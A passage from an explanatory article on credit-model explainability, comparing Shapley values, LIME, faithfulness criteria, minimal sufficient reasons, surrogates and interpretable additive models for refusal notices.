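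For the eight shared features, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.43, so the two methods ordered 20 of the 28 possible pairs the same way and 8 the opposite way. With so few features, this is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The paper suggests combining the methods by taking the features that either or both select, since averaging their scores would rely on an order they don't share.

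An earlier comparison, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), found less overlap on a German credit data set, where LIME shared only six top features with the SHAP programs. Unsurprisingly, the SHAP programs had the same top ten, since they all estimate Shapley values.

Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence of accuracy, because methods that share a flaw can agree. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because LIME describes how the score changes near the applicant, whereas Shapley values divide the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among the features, and the reference may be far from the applicant. Running a second method is most useful for finding applicants whose reasons need a closer look, but it can't show which method is right.

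### Three accuracy criteria that disagree

Researchers have tried to settle such disputes by scoring explanations for faithfulness, but the scores disagree too. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, published in November 2026, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega compare three common criteria:

- **Infidelity** treats the contributions as forecasts. The evaluator changes some inputs, compares the actual change in the score with the change that the contributions predict, and averages the squared errors. Lower is better.
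- **Sufficiency** tests whether the named features are enough to produce the score. The evaluator keeps only those features, resets the rest, and measures how much of the score disappears. Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** tests whether the score depends on the named features. The evaluator resets only those and measures the fall. Higher is better.

They then construct a model with four yes-or-no inputs in which switching an input on never lowers the score. With all four on, the score is 20. Switching off one input at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations of the same score, each naming its two largest contributions, get these results:

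| Explanation | Contributions of inputs 1 to 4 | Inputs named | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Infidelity ranks explanation A above C, but comprehensiveness reverses the order. Explanation A predicts every single change perfectly, but inputs 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1. Two competing vendors could therefore each truthfully report that their tool scored best on faithfulness by using different criteria.

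Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement would not remove the conflict, because each criterion tests a different claim. A list of features does not specify whether the score depends on them or whether they are enough to produce it. An evaluator must choose which altered inputs to compare, which model responses support the explanation, and how to combine the results. The explanation's purpose must justify these choices.

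For refusal notices, the choice of reference is fairly well settled. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that it should be close to the standard for approval. They cite the CFPB method that uses such a reference and the notice's educational purpose, since applicants learn more from seeing where they fell short of that standard. In their illustration, Nair and colleagues instead used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature.

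How explanations should treat interactions between features is still an open question. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything on its own. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
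| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A two-reason notice based on Shapley values lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the bureau had misreported the applicant's utilisation, the applicant would not know from the notice to check it.

The accuracy criteria give conflicting results in this case. The Shapley notice is better on sufficiency, because delinquency and inquiries alone account for 5.5 of the total 9.5, more than any other pair. Naming delinquency and utilisation is better on comprehensiveness, because resetting both lowers the log-odds by 7, compared with 5.5 for delinquency and inquiries.

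Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can miss factors that matter jointly. Suppose a model adds one penalty if an applicant has either or both of two problems, and the applicant has both. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither problem appears to matter. The regulation does not specify how to treat joint effects, and Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a replacement rule.

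The problem is smaller when the notice can list four reasons, since all four factors in the example would then appear. A reviewer can still run both calculations and flag every refusal in which correcting one unnamed factor would have led to approval, because an incomplete notice harms those applicants most.

### The case for post-hoc methods

Defenders of post-hoc methods can point out that some of them work. Several tools in the FinRegLab study beat demanding benchmarks on models with hundreds of features, and the accurate ones mostly agreed once the researchers considered related features together. On this view, conflicting results come from poor tools, or from asking which of three nearly identical delinquency fields matters most when the applicant only needs to hear "delinquency". Post-hoc methods let a lender keep a more accurate model, and FinRegLab's guide says they hold the promise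 of combining the performance of complex models with enough transparency to meet legal requirements.

In US notices, lenders have to name the principal factors but don't have to give their size or order, so two methods that share eight of ten features conflict less than their rankings suggest. Shapley values can also be calculated exactly for tree ensembles. With six groups of variables, Sudjianto and Burakov needed 64 model evaluations for each comparison applicant, or 3,200 for a group of 50. Any reviewer with the model and the list of comparison applicants can reproduce the values.

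These are good arguments for a lender that groups its features sensibly, fixes its reference rule in advance and checks the results, but they do not help one that has bought a tool and never tested it. The 2023 results suggest that some such tools are useless. Explanations also depend on the choice of reference even when features are grouped, and FinRegLab notes that this choice can matter as much as the choice of method.

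A short list of reasons also has limits that better software will not remove. Blattner and colleagues caution that a feature a tool picks out partly reflects the influence of others that correlate with it, and that reducing a model to a few main drivers can hide how it treats unusual cases. A validation team should therefore test unusual files, such as those of applicants with very short credit records or a recent bankruptcy, even if they make up a tiny share of refusals.

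## Making the path short enough to read

An accurate explanation can still be too long for anyone to check. A boosted model with 200 trees of depth 4 applies up to 800 tests to each applicant, and it can test the same variable many times. In *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, Krishnamoorthy describes a heart-disease model that might check one exercise-test reading in 30 trees, at 15 different thresholds. A lender can shorten the explanation or build a model that needs less explanation.

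### Counting the conditions

Krishnamoorthy measures reading load in two ways. Model inspection units count the conditions on every path to a leaf, plus any terms outside the trees, all of which someone would have to read to check the whole model. Instance inspection units count only the conditions that apply to one case, averaged over the test data.

The worked model has 18 conditions, eight in tree 1 and five in each of the other trees, and the refused applicant's trace uses six of them. An ensemble of 200 trees of depth 4 can have 12,800 conditions (200 trees × 16 paths × 4 conditions per path). Zhao and Cochran's XGBoost model, with 1,414 trees and up to seven conditions per path, could have up to 1.27 million.

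These counts treat every condition as equally hard to read, and Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that they do not measure mental effort. As a rough guide to what people can handle, *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek, 2024) cites psychological research in which people could understand logical rules with about five to nine conditions.

### The facts that settle a decision

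Many tests on a path make no difference to the decision. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) calls a set of facts about an applicant sufficient if everyone who shares those facts gets the same decision, whatever the rest of their data. A sufficient set is a minimal sufficient reason if no smaller part of it is sufficient.

To check whether a set of facts is sufficient for a refusal, a reviewer keeps those facts and gives the applicant the most favourable values for everything else. The refused applicant in the worked model has 82% utilisation, no late payments, a 2-year-old file and 4 inquiries, and the cutoff is a log-odds of −1.386:

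| Facts kept | Lowest possible log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | −1.9 | Could be approved |
| Utilisation and late payments | −1.9 | Could be approved |
| File age, inquiries and late payments | −2.4 | Could be approved |
| Utilisation and file age | −1.1 | Always refused |
| Utilisation and inquiries | −1.0 | Always refused |

This applicant therefore has two minimal sufficient reasons for refusal: "utilisation above 70% and a file younger than 3 years" and "utilisation above 70% and more than 2 inquiries". The test for late payments is redundant, because the lender would refuse this person with or without a late payment. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, recommend stating reasons as ranges like these, which tell the reader more than the applicant's exact values. Either reason replaces a trace of six tests.

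*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) points out that a minimal reason is not always the smallest one. The worked model refuses everyone who has paid late, since the log-odds cannot then fall below −1.3. The second applicant has one late payment, 82% utilisation, a 2-year-old file and 2 inquiries, so the late payment alone is a sufficient reason for refusal. Utilisation and file age together are also a minimal sufficient reason, because neither is enough alone, but that reason contains two facts instead of one.

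A sufficient reason for a refusal must include at least one feature from each set of changes that would reverse the refusal. Otherwise, the applicant could reverse it without changing any feature in the reason. For the first applicant, lower utilisation would reverse the refusal, and so would an older file combined with fewer inquiries. Every sufficient reason must therefore contain utilisation and either file age or inquiries. Izza and colleagues use this relationship to list all the reasons for a path in a single tree.

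### How much of a path is redundant

For a single tree, a short program can remove the redundant tests. It drops one feature from the path and checks whether the applicant could now reach a leaf with a different decision. If so, it puts the feature back. It repeats this for each feature on the path.

Izza and colleagues trained trees on a large collection of public data sets with two learning programs. On average, 32.1% of the paths in one program's trees and 46.9% in the other's were redundant, meaning that they included at least one feature the decision did not need. The first program's tree for the "lending" data set had 23 paths. Of these, 73% were redundant, and they covered 80% of possible inputs. About a quarter of the features on the redundant paths were unnecessary. On the German credit data, 38% of paths were redundant, and they covered 10% of possible inputs. Coverage is measured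 over possible inputs, not real applicants, so the share of actual decisions affected could be higher or lower.

Better training cannot always prevent unnecessary tests in a path. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. A tree has to check the signs one after another, so an applicant who has only the last one gets a path with ten tests, although that sign alone is a sufficient reason for the refusal. Izza and colleagues prove that every tree that applies such a rule correctly has a path like this.

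Shortening is much harder for an ensemble. Bassan, Amir and colleagues prove in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) that checking whether a set of facts is sufficient is quick for one tree but coNP-complete for an ensemble, so no known method is fast in every case. This is true even when every tree is tiny, but the problem becomes manageable if there are only a few trees. According to *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), finding the smallest sufficient set is hard even for a single tree, although it is easy to find a minimal set, one that stops being sufficient if any fact is removed.

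These are worst-case results, and a lender can often use a cautious shortcut. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) describes reasons based on the worst-case score of each tree. For a refusal, the program fixes the chosen facts and adds up the lowest value that each tree could still return. If the total is still above the cutoff, those facts are sufficient for the refusal. The shortcut never accepts insufficient facts, but it can miss some short reasons because the lowest values in two trees may require contradictory data, such as low utilisation in one and high utilisation in the other.

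If each feature moves risk in the same direction in every tree, these contradictions cannot arise, because the same favourable profile gives the lowest value in every tree. The reviewer then needs to score only one invented applicant per set of facts. The worked model has this property, so the figures in the table are exact.

### What a short reason leaves out

The refused applicant has two equally short reasons, and which one the program finds depends on the order in which it tries to drop features. If it tries to drop inquiries before file age, it keeps utilisation and file age. If it tries file age first, it keeps utilisation and inquiries. A lender could choose the order that produces the more convenient reason.

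*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that the number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features, even in shallow trees, so listing them all is not a general solution. The paper suggests sorting the features instead, into those that appear in every sufficient reason, in some, or in none. For a single tree, a program can do this quickly without listing the reasons. In the worked example, which is small enough to do by hand, utilisation appears in every reason, file age and inquiries in some, and late payments in none, which is more than a reviewer would learn from either reason alone.

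Showing a reviewer only one short reason for a decision can also hide bias in the classifier. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) describes an admissions classifier that uses a protected feature, whether the applicant comes from a rich hometown. One successful applicant, Robin, has five sufficient reasons, and three of them include the hometown. The decision about Robin is not biased, because Robin would have been admitted from any town, but those three reasons prove that the classifier will treat someone else differently because of their hometown. A reviewer who sees only one of the two reasons that leave out the hometown would miss this. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) gives the general rule that a decision is biased only if every one of its sufficient reasons includes a protected feature, whereas a classifier is biased if any reason for any of its decisions does.

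Data errors can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose the lender's system reads a missing-value code of 99 as the refused applicant's number of late payments. The estimate rises from 45% to 55%, but the decision and both short reasons stay the same. A reader can see the 99 in the full trace. For a safer applicant, the same error can cause a refusal.

The guarantee also covers only the decision. As *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) explains for boosted trees, the usual definition of a correct reason refers to the predicted class. An applicant with 82% utilisation and a 2-year-old file can have an estimated risk anywhere from 25% to 55%, depending on the other two features. If the lender also uses the estimate to set interest rates, a reason for a refusal does not explain the rate an approved applicant would get from the same model.

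A sufficient reason also cannot simply be copied into a refusal notice. American lenders may not omit a principal reason, and the sufficient reason here, utilisation and file age, leaves out inquiries, which ranked second in the comparison with the low-risk applicant.

Some methods shorten the reasons further by weakening the guarantee. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) uses reasons that hold with high probability. For a tree trained to detect spam, this cut the average reason from 10 features to 5 at a precision above 0.95. Another option is to check a rule only against past cases. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, summarise one high-risk prediction with a rule that 700 earlier cases also met, and their model had rated all 700 as high risk. The next applicant who meets the rule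 could still get a different result. Such a rule may be acceptable for helping a loan officer understand the model, but it is weak support for a statement to a refused applicant.

The full trace should stay on file even when people read only the short reason, because the short reason may omit a forbidden field or an impossible value.

### Surrogate models

Instead of shortening each explanation, a developer can train a simple model, called a surrogate, to imitate the complex one and let people read that. For the worked model, a surrogate tree might have two tests, refusing anyone with a late payment and then anyone with utilisation above 70%. This tree makes the same decision as the full model in 15 of the full model's 17 regions.

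In the other two regions, the surrogate disagrees with the lender's decision. Someone with 60% utilisation, no late payments, a 2-year-old file and 4 inquiries has an estimated risk of 29%, so the lender refuses. The surrogate would approve this person, so it contains no reason for the refusal. The lender approves someone with 80% utilisation, an 8-year-old file and 1 inquiry, whose estimated risk is 13%, but the surrogate would refuse them. File age and inquiries decide both cases, and the surrogate includes neither.

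A tree can have a high overall agreement rate and still be wrong often in some leaves. Nemecek and colleagues found a similar weakness in shallow trees that predict outcomes directly. On one benchmark, a standard tree had a leaf that was right for only 57.1% of new cases. When they trained a tree to be as accurate as possible in its worst leaf, the lowest leaf accuracy rose to 86.5%. The method worked less well for predicting reoffending, where the tree still had a leaf that was right only 60% of the time.

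To recover the lost accuracy, they put a separate XGBoost model in each leaf. They consider the tree a valid explanation whenever XGBoost agrees with it, which happens in most cases. In the remaining cases, the decision has no valid explanation, and a lender would have to explain it another way. A validator given a surrogate should check how often it agrees with the real model in each leaf, particularly among refused applicants.

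A surrogate can be a regression instead of a tree. In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues used American credit files to test a logistic regression that imitated a neural network with the same 30 inputs. Among consumers whom the network scored at 400, the regression's scores ranged from 348 to 563. The two models' top reasons differed for 95% of consumers. For one consumer, the network's main reason was the number of collections, while the regression's was card utilisation, which was not among the network's top four. For another, all four of the regression's reasons differed from the network's.

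The researchers work for Equifax, the credit bureau that sells the neural network, so they had an interest in the result. The 95% also includes cases where the same reasons came out in a different order. They count these as failures because, they write, US regulations require lenders to list reasons in order of importance. The CFPB's official comments on refusal notices do not require this. Still, the range of scores alone shows that the regression was a poor copy. A lender that used it for notices would often name factors that were not the principal reasons for the refusal.

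### Models with pairs of features

A lender can avoid the need for an imitation by limiting the complexity of the model itself. The scorecard is the strictest version, because each line depends on one characteristic. Additive models with pairwise terms relax this a little:

$$F(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Each *f_j* is a curve for one feature, and each *f_jk* is a two-way table for a pair of features. The best-known program of this kind is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which chooses the pairs automatically.

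Boosted trees with at most two tests per path also have this form, because each leaf depends on no more than two features. That means the worked model can be rewritten as a scorecard with a few extra lines. Everyone starts at −2.9:

| Condition | Added to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Utilisation above 50% | +0.7 |
| Utilisation above 70% | a further +0.3 |
| Any late payment | +0.9 |
| Any late payment, and utilisation at most 50% | a further +0.7 |
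| File younger than 3 years, and utilisation above 50% | +0.8 |
| More than 2 inquiries, and no late payments | +0.5 |
| More than 2 inquiries, and utilisation above 70% | +0.4 |

The refused applicant collects 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 2.7, which gives −0.2, the same as the three trees. Unlike a surrogate, this table matches the model for every applicant. It has 11 conditions instead of 18, and the reduction grows with the number of trees. A thousand such trees on 20 features would reduce to 20 curves and at most 190 two-way tables. Because 190 tables are too many to read, developers also limit the number of feature pairs. Trees with seven tests per path cannot usually be rewritten this way.

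The table also makes odd model behaviour easier to notice. A late payment adds 1.6 to the log-odds for a light card user with few inquiries, but only 0.4 for the refused applicant. A validator might ask whether the data support such a large difference.

A separate constraint fixes the direction of each feature's effect. Chen and colleagues do this by replacing a feature with a series of yes-or-no questions and not allowing negative weights. For FICO's external risk rating, where low values indicate higher risk, they ask whether the rating is below 64, below 71, below 76 and below 81. The weights are 0.782, 0.748, 0.595 and 0.768, so a lower rating can only add risk. XGBoost can also enforce directions. The constraint prevents reasons that imply an applicant should borrow more, but it does not shorten the path.

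### Results on credit data

Chen and colleagues tested their approach on the FICO home-equity data, which have about 10,000 records and 23 features. They sorted the features into ten groups, such as delinquency and length of credit history. A small additive model turns each group into its own default probability, and a final layer combines the ten. A reader can look at the ten results first and open only the groups that matter. They also tested a version without groups. These are average AUCs from ten rounds of testing on held-out data:

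| Model | Directions enforced | AUC with yes-or-no features | AUC with original features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, ten groups | Yes | 0.806 | – |
| Additive, no groups | Yes | 0.805 | – |
| Logistic regression | No | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| XGBoost | No | 0.800 | 0.782 |
| Random forest | No | 0.757 | 0.744 |

The additive models did at least as well as XGBoost, and enforcing directions did not reduce performance. Differences of a few thousandths mean little, since results varied by about 0.025 between rounds. Preparing the features made more difference than choosing the algorithm. Bücker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, but they used the same data, so their study is not independent confirmation.

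McBurnett and colleagues compared models on 45,000 customers of a European consumer lender. Their neural network with enforced directions reached a Gini of 0.421 using 30 variables, against 0.424 for an unconstrained XGBoost model using 80. The XGBoost model counted a high loan payment relative to income in one customer's favor. This is a strong argument for enforcing directions, which the researchers could also have done in XGBoost. Their network produces sensible reasons, but a reviewer cannot follow its calculation line by line as on a scorecard.

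### One tree for each variable

Krishnamoorthy's own model limits where each variable can appear. The method builds a list of candidate features, including simple combinations of two variables. It then grows at most ten shallow trees, and no tree may use a variable that an earlier tree has used. Finally, it replaces the trees' leaf values with weights from a single logistic regression, which sets many of those weights to zero. Variables that no tree has used can enter the regression directly.

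The worked model breaks this rule because utilisation appears in trees 1 and 3. Under the rule, a single tree would have to contain the whole effect of utilisation, including its interactions with file age and inquiries, so the reader would need to check only that tree.

Krishnamoorthy compared the method with five others on 12 data sets. One of the five, RuleFit, extracts if-then rules from trees and combines them in a regression.

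| Model | Mean AUC | Conditions in the whole model, mean (median) | Conditions per prediction, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree per variable | 0.830 | 72 (37) | 30.0 (14.4) |
| RuleFit | 0.831 | 78 (68) | 78.1 (67.5) |
| EBM | 0.853 | 13,597 (514) | 28.7 (14.5) |
| XGBoost | 0.838 | 1,773 (1,034) | 279.2 (216.9) |
| Random forest | 0.837 | 8,759 (4,844) | 341.7 (321.5) |

The new method reduced the number of conditions in the whole model by a factor of between 9 and 87 compared with XGBoost, depending on the data set. It was slightly but significantly less accurate than XGBoost and EBM. EBM was the most accurate model on average and needed about as few conditions per prediction as the new method. EBM's total for the whole model is high because the count includes every small step on every curve, which probably exaggerates the work of reading this kind of model. On a breast cancer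 data set with 30 features, the total was more than 12,000 conditions, but a person would look at 30 charts and perhaps a few two-way tables.

None of the 12 data sets is about credit. Krishnamoorthy describes them as clinical, although one is for classifying crabs. The 87-fold reduction comes from a 160-row set whose listed subject is "structured interaction". Ten of the 12 have fewer than 500 cases, and the XGBoost models had no more than 200 trees. A lender with hundreds of thousands of accounts and hundreds of variables might reduce the reading by more, but it might also lose more accuracy by using only ten trees.

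The rule also treats each column in a table as a separate variable, which is a weakness for credit data because utilisation and total debt, for example, both rise with the same card balance. Two trees could each contain part of the effect of one large balance, and the model would still satisfy the rule.

### The dispute over interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is probably the best-known critic of explaining complex models after the fact. In a 2019 article, she urged people to use models that are interpretable in themselves for high-stakes decisions instead. Explanations from a separate method can differ from what the model calculated, and two of them can contradict each other. A readable model avoids these problems because its own calculation serves as the explanation. The FICO study, which Rudin co-wrote with Chen, applies this argument to lending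 and concludes that complex models may not be necessary for assessing credit risk.

The credit evidence supports the accuracy part of this argument for small, well-prepared data sets, but it is less clear for large ones. In Zhao and Cochran's data, XGBoost ranked borrowers better than a segmented logistic regression and approved 2.5 percentage points more applicants at a 3% cutoff. A lender with 400,000 applications a year would approve 10,000 more, so much of the harm from insisting on a scorecard falls on applicants.

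However, that comparison was with a traditional scorecard. An additive model with pairwise terms and carefully chosen bands might close much of the gap, as it did on the FICO data. Running one on the same accounts would show whether it does.

Rudin's faithfulness objection is convincing for surrogates, and the Equifax comparison illustrates the problem. It is weaker for Shapley values calculated exactly from the trees, because they use the model itself rather than an imitation of it. Those values depend on the reference applicant, but so do the reasons from a scorecard. On Bücker and colleagues' scorecard, the same refusal had two different main reasons, depending on the comparison group.

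Chen and colleagues illustrate contradictory explanations with a credit report that praises low card use but also warns that having fewer than five accounts looks risky. They ask whether the consumer should use more credit or less. But both statements could come from a readable scorecard, with one line for utilisation and another for the number of accounts. The consumer doesn't know how large each effect is.

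Readable models can also produce poor reasons. Chen and colleagues explain one applicant's estimated risk of 95.2% by picking the two most important groups of features and then the top two factors in each. The third factor is an average credit history of 48 months or less, and the fourth is an average of 69 months or less. Anyone who meets the third also meets the fourth, so the fourth adds nothing. Any reader can spot this, which supports Rudin's side, but someone still has to check the reasons.

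There is also usually more than one readable model. When Krishnamoorthy retrained the method on different parts of a heart-disease data set, the most common combination of three variables appeared in only 4 of 15 runs. In another test, Krishnamoorthy removed one variable at a time and selected ten alternative models, none of which lost more than 0.01 of AUC. Two lenders with equally accurate and equally readable models could therefore give the same applicant different reasons, each accurate for that lender's model.

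Errors in the model itself are the harder problem for defenders of complex models. Shapley values can measure a leaked field's contribution exactly, so exact values don't rule out a leak. Outsiders could find the leaks in XtracTree's rules because Charlier and Makarenkov printed a tree short enough to read. Nobody could have found them by reading 1,414 trees. Programs can search a large model for known kinds of fault, but a person reading a table of 11 conditions can notice a fault that nobody thought to search for.

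The lender should therefore have to justify using the complex model. Before approving one, a validation team should ask for a comparison with an additive model that has enforced directions and a limited number of pairs, as well as with the lender's old scorecard. If the gap in AUC on a later year's borrowers is within the range of chance, the lender has shown no gain from the extra 1,400 trees. If the gap is large and holds up, the lender has a reasonable case for the complex model, provided it keeps the full traces and calculates its reasons from the model that made the decision.
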